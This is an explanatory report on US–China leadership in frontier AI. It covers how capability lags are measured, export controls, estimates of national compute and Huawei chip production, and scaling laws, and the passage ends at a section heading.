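# How export controls, compute and model distillation shape national leadership in frontier AI

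## What it means to lead in frontier AI, and how the gap is measured

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. At the end of 2026, the best ones come from three US companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai are the closest rivals. Since October 2022, the US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China to keep its lead, and much of the argument over that policy is about how big the lead is. Estimates published in 2026 range from zero to about nine months.

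### The basic terms

Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, over huge amounts of text and practice tasks until its outputs are good. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Both training and inference need compute (computing power), which comes mostly from AI chips, processors that do simple arithmetic on many numbers at once.

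Chips differ in processing power, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. An Nvidia H100, announced in 2022, counts as 1, and a chip with twice its rated processing power counts as 2. US export rules instead use total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the operation. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. It can do about twice as many 8-bit operations, and the formula multiplies by bit length so that both give the same TPP.

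An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to sell or transfer listed goods, software or technology to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the term "open source" for the rarer models whose developers also publish the training data and code. Closed models such as Claude and GPT stay on servers the developer controls, and customers send requests to them. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It can pass on some of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the original cost.

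### What a country can lead in

A country can lead by having the most capable models, by using AI most widely at home, or by supplying the largest share of the AI that other countries use. The same country may not lead in all three ways. A government that wants to find flaws in a rival's software before anyone else needs the most capable model available, while a company that wants to sort its invoices can use a less capable one and will consider the price.

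The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, has evidence on price. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) found the Chinese model cheaper to run than an American model of similar ability on five of seven benchmarks. And when NIST, CAISI's parent agency, announced in 2025 that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones, it added that DeepSeek was contributing to a rapid rise in the global use of Chinese models. Revenue is another matter. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the field.)

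Most public argument is about capability, probably because capability is the easiest of the three to score.

### From a score to a number of months

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of marking the answers. A capability lag is the time between one country's first model to reach a given level of benchmark performance and another country's first model to reach that level.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) merges many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. So suppose a Chinese model scores 7 points below the best American one. Then

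lag = 7 points ÷ 14 points per year = half a year, or about six months.

The lag in months depends as much on how fast the leader improves as on the gap in points. Models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, and at that pace a 7-point gap would be a lag of fourteen months.

Real cases are messier, because the frontier moves in jumps. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Epoch scores it at 157.3. No record-setting American model has exactly that score. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes the choices: count from the next frontier model above, which makes the lag look short, count from the next one below, which makes it look long, or fit a smooth line. Epoch's data give these results, with simple division as a fourth method:

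| Method | Reference point | Lag of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Next frontier model above | GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6), 5 March 2026 | 133 days |
| Next frontier model below | GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2), 5 February 2026 | 161 days |
| Trend line | Reaches 157.3 around 10 February 2026 | about 156 days |
| Gap to the leader ÷ 14 points a year | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | about 134 days |

If the score is right, the lag is four and a half to five and a half months. Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. The low end implies a lag of seven months, and the high end a lag of under three. The uncertainty in a single score affects the estimate far more than the choice of method does, so headlines reporting a change of a month or so in the gap deserve suspicion.

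### The latest estimates

The most recent dated estimate, from 3 December 2026, puts the best open-weight model about three months behind the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models using the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, whose scale stays constant over time. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. At the time of the estimate, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368.

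But 93 days is the age of the level, which grows daily until someone releases a better model. The lag was 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights. Moonshot had unveiled the model on 23 October (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), and measured to that date the lag is 52 days. All three figures are correct, but the 52-day figure is the closest to a capability lag as defined above.

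The same ambiguity may explain a mismatch in Epoch AI's own figures. In May 2026 it reported that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points since January. At 14 points of progress a year, 8 points is nearly seven months. A likely reason is that the lag in months is measured when a new model catches up, which is when the lag is shortest, while the average gap in points also includes the weeks when the leader has moved ahead and the follower has released nothing.

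Estimates of the lag tend to be longer for cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, had reached the level of closed models from six to seven months earlier. But government evaluations don't clearly show that Chinese models are weaker in cybersecurity than in general. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI matched that model, released in June 2026, to a US model from December 2025 in overall ability and to one from February 2026 in cybersecurity, a lag of about six months overall and four in cybersecurity.

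The difficulty and length of the tasks seem to matter more than the field. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, gives the detail: GLM-5.2 was 4.3 months behind on 70 tests of narrow skills, and the gap was somewhat longer on extended simulated attacks. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with these developers.)

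The gap was widest on the hardest tasks. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly asked Kimi K3 to build working attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. It never gained full control of the target, while the leading US models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. Both institutes call these results preliminary, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based only on the Chrome test. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible reason the model does better on other tasks.

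In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months. Raschka's measurement a week later is much lower, but Ahmed was describing a possible future lag.

### Tests that favour one side

CAISI's best-known estimate of the gap is eight months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months.

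CAISI assigns each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. It models the chance of success as σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that equals one half when ability and difficulty match. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then measures the gap by finding when a US model first reached the evaluated model's ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on the resulting scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5 had more than ten times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

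That difference comes mostly from tasks such as PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a program in another programming language (DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%), and a set of abstract puzzles (46% and 79%). Outsiders cannot freely download either test, and DeepSeek did not report results for either. Little of the difference comes from mathematics, where DeepSeek scored 96% or 97% on all three tests and GPT-5.5 scored 99% or 100% on two of them, because scores this close to the maximum leave little room for a gap.

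This could mean that public scores run too high, perhaps because developers pick benchmarks that flatter them and public questions leak into training data. It could also mean that an American agency picked tests that suit American models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* raises the suspicion that CAISI has a political agenda, and cites independent measurements in which the gap is roughly constant rather than widening. The suspicion has some basis, since CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, and the Commerce Secretary greeted its 2025 report with the words "American AI dominates".

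Still, the eight-month estimate is fairly well supported. CAISI committed to its set of tests before seeing the results. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six on public ones, so the pattern is not unique to CAISI. Epoch's index, which CAISI does not control, puts DeepSeek V4 Pro at 149.2, a level GPT-5 passed eight and a half months earlier. The same method puts GLM-5.2 almost seven months behind, a larger gap than CAISI's six.

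The eight-month estimate, which is based on DeepSeek V4 Pro, is fair for DeepSeek but too long for China as a whole. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out four days earlier, scores higher on Epoch's index, and was only about five months behind.

The claim that the gap has vanished involves a similar mistake in the other direction. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), published the day after Kimi K3's release, included among its evidence that Kimi K3 had passed Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in the text ranking of Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Epoch's index rates the two models as equal. But Opus 4.8 was no longer the best American model, because Claude Fable 5 had come out in June.

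Extrapolating a trend from a single index can mislead. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the shrinking gap on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin did not believe this projection, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days.

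A percentage gap in scores is almost useless for judging how far behind a country is in time, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, puts it at about 3%. Kimi K3's score on the ECI was also just 3% below Claude Fable 5's, which amounted to a lag of more than four months. A whole year of progress at the frontier is less than 9% of the leader's score.

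### Open models, closed models and unreleased ones

Many of these estimates compare open models with closed ones, but readers take them as comparisons of China with the United States. The two comparisons nearly coincide in late 2026 because the best open-weight models are Chinese, though this was not always so. Llama 3.1, an American open model, was 71 days behind American closed models at its release in 2024, by Raschka's count. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December 2026, was 177 days behind, further back than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Epoch AI compares the two countries directly and finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

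All of these figures count only models that the public can see. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The effect on the lag is simple to write down:

real lag = public lag + time US developers hold a model back − time Chinese developers hold one back.

The gap between public releases probably understates the real gap, because Chinese developers that compete for users by giving their weights away have good reason to publish quickly. Suppose Chinese models come out three months after comparable US models, and US companies keep a model in-house for four months before release while Chinese companies do so for only one month. The real lag is then six months. These holding times are invented, since developers seldom disclose them.

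CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 give some indication of how much counting restricted models can widen the gap, because they included Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had opened only to selected organisations. On the benchmark of Chrome attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, the best publicly released US model tested scored 41%, and Mythos Preview scored 57%. Counting Mythos Preview therefore nearly doubles the gap, from 20 to 36 percentage points. But on CAISI's other cyber benchmark, the publicly available GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview, so counting the restricted model did not change the gap.

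## How much AI compute the United States and China have and can make

The United States has several times as much AI compute as China, though its models are only months ahead. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that about 72% of new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself.

### Where the chips are, who owns them and who uses them

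Customs records are a good guide because almost all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan. The American share is still rising and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but a smaller share of computing power, because its buyers depend on weaker chips, partly as a result of the export rules.

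Counting by owner gives China about half as much. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest US cloud companies. This estimate leaves out smuggled chips, which may explain most of the difference. Google's 5 million H100e are roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million, with about 1 million owned by Chinese companies. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 is 660,000 H100e. Adding them brings China to about 1.7 million, or between 8% and 9% of the world total.

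Figures from inside China imply a similar total. Trivium China (2026) puts Inner Mongolia, a hub of the data centre boom, at 277 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion operations a second), or roughly 17% of the national total. The whole country would then have about 1,630 exaflops, equivalent to 1.6 million H100e if these are 16-bit operations.

A chip's location and owner don't show who uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. SpaceX owns Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, and Anthropic and the coding company Cursor both use it. Chinese developers can likewise rent Nvidia chips in third countries, and those chips don't count as Chinese by location or ownership. Epoch AI says its ownership data do not track use. Use matters most for competition between models, so both percentages probably understate the compute available to Chinese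 developers.

It is hard to know how far the available data understate China's compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot find out how Chinese firms use American compute unless cloud companies have to check who their customers are. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound, because coverage is thin and China discloses little.

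US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the United States to have 80% of the world's computing power by 2028, as reported in IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* (2026). The forecast is plausible, though Bessent has an obvious interest in it. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so most of the computing power in 2028 will come from chips sold after 2026. To reach 80% of the total, the American share of new chips would have to rise only a few points above 78%.

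### The largest data centres

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, runs one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its capacity from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on the roofs, then estimated how much heat these could remove and, from that, how much electricity the computers inside could draw. They used Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips filled each building, assuming that chips enter use four months after they are sold. They estimate that the site holds about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equal to 81,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

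| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Horinger as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 81,000 H100e | 1,112,000 H100e | 7% |
| Power for computers | 170 MW | 946 MW | 18% |
| Compute per megawatt | about 480 H100e | about 1,180 H100e | 41% |

The data come from Epoch AI's entries *Huawei Horinger* and *Colossus 2*, and the last row is calculated from them by division. The entries also give capital costs of $6.4 billion for Horinger and $35.8 billion for Colossus 2. Both work out to about $38 million per megawatt, which suggests that the same formula produced both, so they don't show whether building in China is cheaper.

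China probably has a larger site than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts another campus in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance, at 123,000 H100e, or 11% of Colossus 2. It could reach 388,000 in late 2027, while Horinger is projected to have 141,000 in early 2028. Colossus 2 should already have 1.8 million by early 2027.

### What goes into an AI chip, and what China lacks

An AI chip has two main components, according to Epoch AI's study of Huawei's prospects. The logic die is a piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacked memory dies that feed it data fast enough to keep it running. Both sit on an interposer, a base layer with thousands of tiny wires that connect them. China has trouble with nearly every step of making these chips, but more with some steps than others.

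**Lithography.** A lithography machine uses light to print circuits onto a silicon wafer. US export controls keep the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), out of China. SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes most of Huawei's logic dies, therefore has to use older machines and print the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and riskier. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors onto a square millimetre. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that works for Nvidia, fits about 224 million, and Epoch AI expects this twofold advantage to last through 2030. Chinese researchers have outlined a way to make transistors of the 3-nanometre class and below with the older machines, according to DIGITIMES's *Weekly news roundup* (2026), but the method is still far from production.

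**Yield.** Some dies on every wafer have defects and don't work. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies is

yield = e^(−D × A),

where A is the area of the die and D the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone chip of 137 mm². If 70% of these dies work, D is about 0.0026 per mm², and only 12% of dies of 800 mm² would work. This probably explains an odd choice by Huawei. Its 2025 flagship, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 mm², and its 2026 flagship, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400 mm². With the same D, the yield would be 18% for the larger die and 35% for the smaller one, so Huawei gets about twice as much working silicon from each wafer. The price is that the new chip counts as 0.5 H100e and the old one as 0.76.

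**Memory** is the tightest limit in 2026. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply Nvidia's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). China's largest memory maker, CXMT, had only begun to make HBM in quantity at the start of 2026. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks in late 2024, just before US controls took effect, and Huawei has relied on them since. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

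China is strong in chip packaging because its firms have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades. Huawei plans to double the performance of its chips in each of the next two generations, through 2028. SMIC's next process will raise transistor density by only about 20%, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, and a bigger package has more parts that can fail.

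Programmers use Nvidia's chips through software called CUDA, and Huawei's through software called CANN. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the Chinese equivalents of CUDA as buggy, unstable and poorly documented. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they still could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

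Chip production counts as American mainly because US companies design the chips and control who gets them. Much of the manufacturing is in Taiwan and South Korea. Even so, when Epoch AI modelled a shock to Taiwan and a break in trade, it found China 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply.

### Huawei against Nvidia in 2026

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output from the number of chips that each source of memory can support. The last column below converts those chips to H100 equivalents (H100e), counting each Ascend 950 as 0.5 and each 910C as 0.76.

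| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | about 380,000 H100e |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 | about 330,000 H100e |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | about 120,000 H100e |
| Ascend 950DT | Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 | about 40,000 H100e |

Huawei's total is 1.5 million chips, which matches the number the Wall Street Journal reported it expects to ship. Epoch AI's conversion gives 880,000 H100e, slightly more than the sum of the rounded column. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips, worth 23 million H100e. That is four times as many chips as Huawei, each nearly seven times as powerful, for about 26 times the total computing power. Measured in H100e, Huawei's output will be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the edge of the confidence intervals.

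Epoch AI infers the amount of smuggled memory from unexplained jumps in two distributors' revenue and calls the result highly speculative. But the estimate accounts for only 80,000 of the 1.5 million chips in the 2026 total, so a large error would make little difference to that total.

Comparing two companies also leaves out each country's other chipmakers. Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI compute that Chinese firms produce, so all of China would make about 1.1 million H100e in 2026. In the United States, Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and makes them with Broadcom. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026 alone, nearly twice what all Chinese firms would make in the full year.

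### Why the gap stays near a hundredfold in 2028

For later years Epoch AI asks how much Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It takes estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how many wafers CXMT will devote to HBM: 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It gives Huawei 75% of the resulting memory in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese designers compete for it, and adds the output of a smaller maker, XMC. Nvidia gets 52% of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44% in 2028. After allowing for yield and for the five months from wafer to finished chip, the calculation is

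compute produced = usable memory × compute per gigabyte of memory.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7× | 9× |
| Compute produced (the product) | about 200× | about 100× |
| Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's | about 0.5% | about 1% |

Huawei still makes only 1% as much compute as Nvidia even though China largely solves its memory problem over these two years, because Nvidia's chips will have far more processing power per gigabyte of memory. Nvidia's B300 has almost seven times the peak performance of Huawei's Ascend 950 at 4-bit arithmetic, and the gap between the two companies' best chips should widen to about 17.5 times in 2027. The first Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024, is due in late 2028.

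The headline figure of 4% for 2026 includes the stockpile, smuggled memory and chips without HBM, while the 1% for 2028 excludes all three, so the difference between them does not show a decline. Counting only chips made with Chinese HBM, Huawei's share doubles from 2026 to 2028, and its output grows from about 120,000 H100e to just under a million.

Epoch AI leaves out chips without HBM because Huawei's published plans to 2029 don't include any more of them. This choice is debatable, since these chips are half of what Huawei makes in 2026. If Huawei kept making them at the 2026 rate, its share in 2028 would be about 1.4%.

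Nvidia's ninefold advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory is also uncertain. It assumes that Nvidia's main chip in 2028, Rubin Ultra, has 256 gigabytes of memory, but early reports put it at a terabyte. With four times the memory and twice the performance, the chip would have half the compute per gigabyte, and Huawei's share would be about 2%. Huawei may also do better than the model assumes. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, note that Huawei presented a faster roadmap in September 2026, but they still think it unlikely to catch up by 2030. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, gives 120 exaflops for a planned cluster of 15,488 chips. If that figure is for 4-bit arithmetic, each chip would be about twice as fast as the model assumes. With the same memory, this would also bring Huawei's share to about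 2%.

Even much larger increases in HBM supply wouldn't close the gap. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China could supply it with in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, China would devote 18 times as many wafers to HBM as at the end of 2026, and Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e. That is at most 18% of Nvidia's likely 2028 output.

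Some sources still overstate the gap. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, argues that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would make less than half of Nvidia's output. A hundredfold increase on 880,000 H100e would be 88 million, close to what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. The claim holds only if the starting point is much lower, such as a count of only the chips that use Chinese HBM.

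### What H100-equivalents miss

All of these comparisons measure arithmetic, but how fast a chip answers users' requests often depends on how quickly it can read data from memory. Huawei would ship 3.2% as much memory bandwidth as Nvidia in 2028, about three times the equivalent figure for arithmetic. Huawei may already offer as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia, based on Epoch AI's assumed prices of $20,000 for an Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, Nvidia's chip still provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar.

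DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, seems to have made a similar calculation. In a leaked transcript of a July 2026 meeting with investors, he reportedly equated 16,000 Huawei chips with 4,000 of Nvidia's. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) checked this four-to-one ratio against an engineering model. The ratio holds for inference, where one Nvidia GB300 does the work of three to five Ascend chips. In training, where chips across the whole cluster must constantly exchange updates, it is eight or ten to one.

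Developers can still train large models on Chinese chips. The delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 of them. Cunningham finds this plausible and estimates that the run took about 33 days, although Meituan has not disclosed the training time or how efficiently it used the chips. The model is well below the frontier. Training a model on the scale of Moonshot's Kimi K3 would take about 49 days on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs and about five days on 50,000 GB300s. A developer can accept 49 days for one final run, but most of the compute goes to the experiments before it, where taking ten times as long is a bigger problem.

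Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend chips into one fast network, while Nvidia's standard rack joins 72 chips. At 0.76 H100e per chip, CloudMatrix has about 290 H100e, compared with about 180 for a rack of B300s at 2.5 H100e each. Huawei's system is therefore more powerful, but it uses more than five times as many chips. Li (2026) reports in *China AI compute race enters supernode era with Huawei Atlas 950 WAIC* that Chinese cloud companies and model developers are turning to such systems for both training and inference.

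Huawei's next system will link 8,192 chips, too many for Huawei to give every pair a full-speed connection. Neighbouring chips communicate quickly, but traffic between distant ones has to share links that may be congested. This suits models built from many small "experts", which send each other very short messages. Performance on other work depends on how well the software keeps traffic between neighbouring chips, and Huawei has not published the measurements needed to assess this. Linking chips helps Huawei use more of their computing power but does not increase the number it can make.

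Cheap electricity has a similar limit. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China's expansion of power generation could help it narrow the gap, and cheap electricity does make weak chips more practical to use. But at the efficiency of Horinger's buildings, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need only 2 or 3 gigawatts, while Nvidia's would need about 20 at the efficiency of Colossus 2. A power shortage is therefore more likely to hold back the United States, and until it does, China will have too few chips to use its surplus electricity.

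DeepSeek is building a data centre in Inner Mongolia with a planned capacity of around a gigawatt and wants to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs there, according to TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg. Those chips would provide about 80,000 H100e, roughly as much compute as the Horinger site, and would take half of all the 950DTs that Huawei can make in 2026. The schedule depends on Huawei's production, and DeepSeek has no plans to train models on these chips. At the efficiency of existing Chinese sites, a full gigawatt would support at most about half the compute that Colossus 2 already has.

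### Do the controls speed up China's own chip industry?

A common argument against export controls is that they strengthen Huawei. Chinese developers who can't buy Nvidia's chips buy Huawei's instead, and Huawei gains revenue and demanding customers who find the faults in its software. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would like to sell chips to those customers. He has called the shift of Chinese AI to Huawei's chips a "horrible outcome" for America, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

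Chinese buyers have switched from Nvidia to Huawei. Nvidia designed its H20 chip for the Chinese market but sold none there in one quarter of 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. By early 2026, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute, which Epoch AI attributes to the pause in Nvidia's exports after the US tightened its controls on the H20. DeepSeek has optimised its V4 model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI thinks such work could start a cycle in which Huawei improves CANN, its software for those chips, by fixing the problems developers run into, and the better software attracts more developers. It also finds that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can.

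Shares in the Chinese memory maker CXMT rose nearly 500% on their first day of trading in 2026, and ByteDance signed a $7 billion supply agreement with the company. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the kind used in AI chips. HBM takes up only about 9% of CXMT's wafers in 2026, so investors were mostly buying a maker of ordinary memory.

Defenders of the controls reply that China was going to develop its own chips anyway. The state set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the first controls on AI chips, and Huawei released CANN in 2018. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also dates China's domestic chip effort to years before the AI boom. The controls therefore did not create the policy, but they may have affected its pace. The fund's largest round came in 2024, after the controls began.

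Huawei has shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad because demand in China exceeds what it can make, Shilov reports. That shortfall casts doubt on a Huawei executive's claim in 2025 that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American curbs. Controls on selling chips to China may send Huawei more orders, but it can't fill them while high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is short, and controls on memory and chipmaking tools are a large part of the reason for that shortage. In 2026, therefore, the chip controls add little to Huawei's output, which is held down by the controls on tools and memory.

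The same shortage weakens the case for selling Nvidia chips to China to keep it dependent on them. CFR considers what would happen if the United States exported three million H200s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s. Huawei would probably still sell every chip it made, even though the exports would be more than three times its output for 2026 and more than China could produce by itself until 2028 or 2029.

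The critics have a stronger case over a longer period. By 2028 memory will be less scarce, so Huawei will have more chips to sell, and the software that Chinese developers wrote during the shortage will make those chips easier to adopt. The controls have also pushed Huawei towards techniques that need no EUV machines. Its main approach is to stack one logic die on top of another, a method it calls LogicFolding. Chinese buyers can still get most of the key bonding tools. The obstacle is yield, because both dies in a stack must work. At the 12% yield from the earlier example, only about one stack in a hundred would work. Huawei is practising on small phone chips and plans its first stacked Ascend for 2030. Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips with denser dies in 2028.

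In the online discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, one participant expects China to remain well behind the United States in compute in 2027, but gives it a serious chance of overtaking after 2030 if it learns to build EUV machines by then and the United States runs short of power. Epoch AI also thinks Chinese EUV machines are unlikely before 2030, though its detailed model of production ends in 2028.

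## How a lead in compute becomes a lead in capability

Since 2022, about seven times as much new AI compute has gone to the United States as to China. A simple formula that converts this ratio into time predicts that, at current growth rates, Chinese models will trail American ones by ten to fourteen months. The measured lag has averaged seven months since 2023, and the best Chinese model of mid-2026 was about five months behind. Either compute matters less than the formula assumes, or Chinese developers have help that isn't included in the chip counts.

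### What a laboratory does with its compute

The most visible use of a laboratory's chips is the final training run. It starts with pretraining, in which the new model processes trillions of words of text and code and learns to predict what comes next. In the next stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts mathematics problems, programming jobs and other tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Before the final run, researchers do many smaller runs to test which design changes are worth keeping. Developers also run existing models to produce synthetic data, such as worked solutions, for training the next model. The rest of the compute runs models for customers, whose payments help fund the other work.

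Laboratories can quickly move chips from one job to another. In August 2026, OpenAI confined Astra, its newest class of model, to more secure systems because of its possible hacking ability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the compute allotted to reinforcement learning (RL) on Astra fell by 59% within a week, but RL on other models took up about 85% of the freed compute. So a laboratory's total compute doesn't show how much goes into making better models, and developers seldom publish the split.

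### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates the compute used in training to the quality of the resulting model. The usual measure of quality is pretraining loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. A probability of one half gives 0.69, and a probability of one quarter gives 1.39. The average over a long text is the loss. In its simplest form the law is

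loss = L₀ + k × C^(−α),

where C is the training compute, L₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes (text is never fully predictable), and k and α are constants.

The exponent α is small. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) measured it at 0.093. At that value, ten times the compute removes 19% of the removable loss, and removing half takes about 1,700 times the compute. Another well-known study, using different text, found 0.154, at which removing half takes about 90 times the compute. In both cases, each further reduction by the same percentage multiplies the compute required, which is why ratios of compute matter here and the lag formula below uses logarithms.

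Developers also use scaling laws to decide how to allocate compute. A 2020 paper led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most of any increase into bigger models. In 2022 a team at DeepMind found that the number of parameters and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, so a developer with a hundred times the compute should train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at the scale of 2023, this correction was equivalent to having as much as 3.7 times the compute. It is an example of algorithmic progress, which lets the same chips produce a better model. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms.

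No comparable law predicts a model's ability from its loss. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, yet GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

### A formula for the lag

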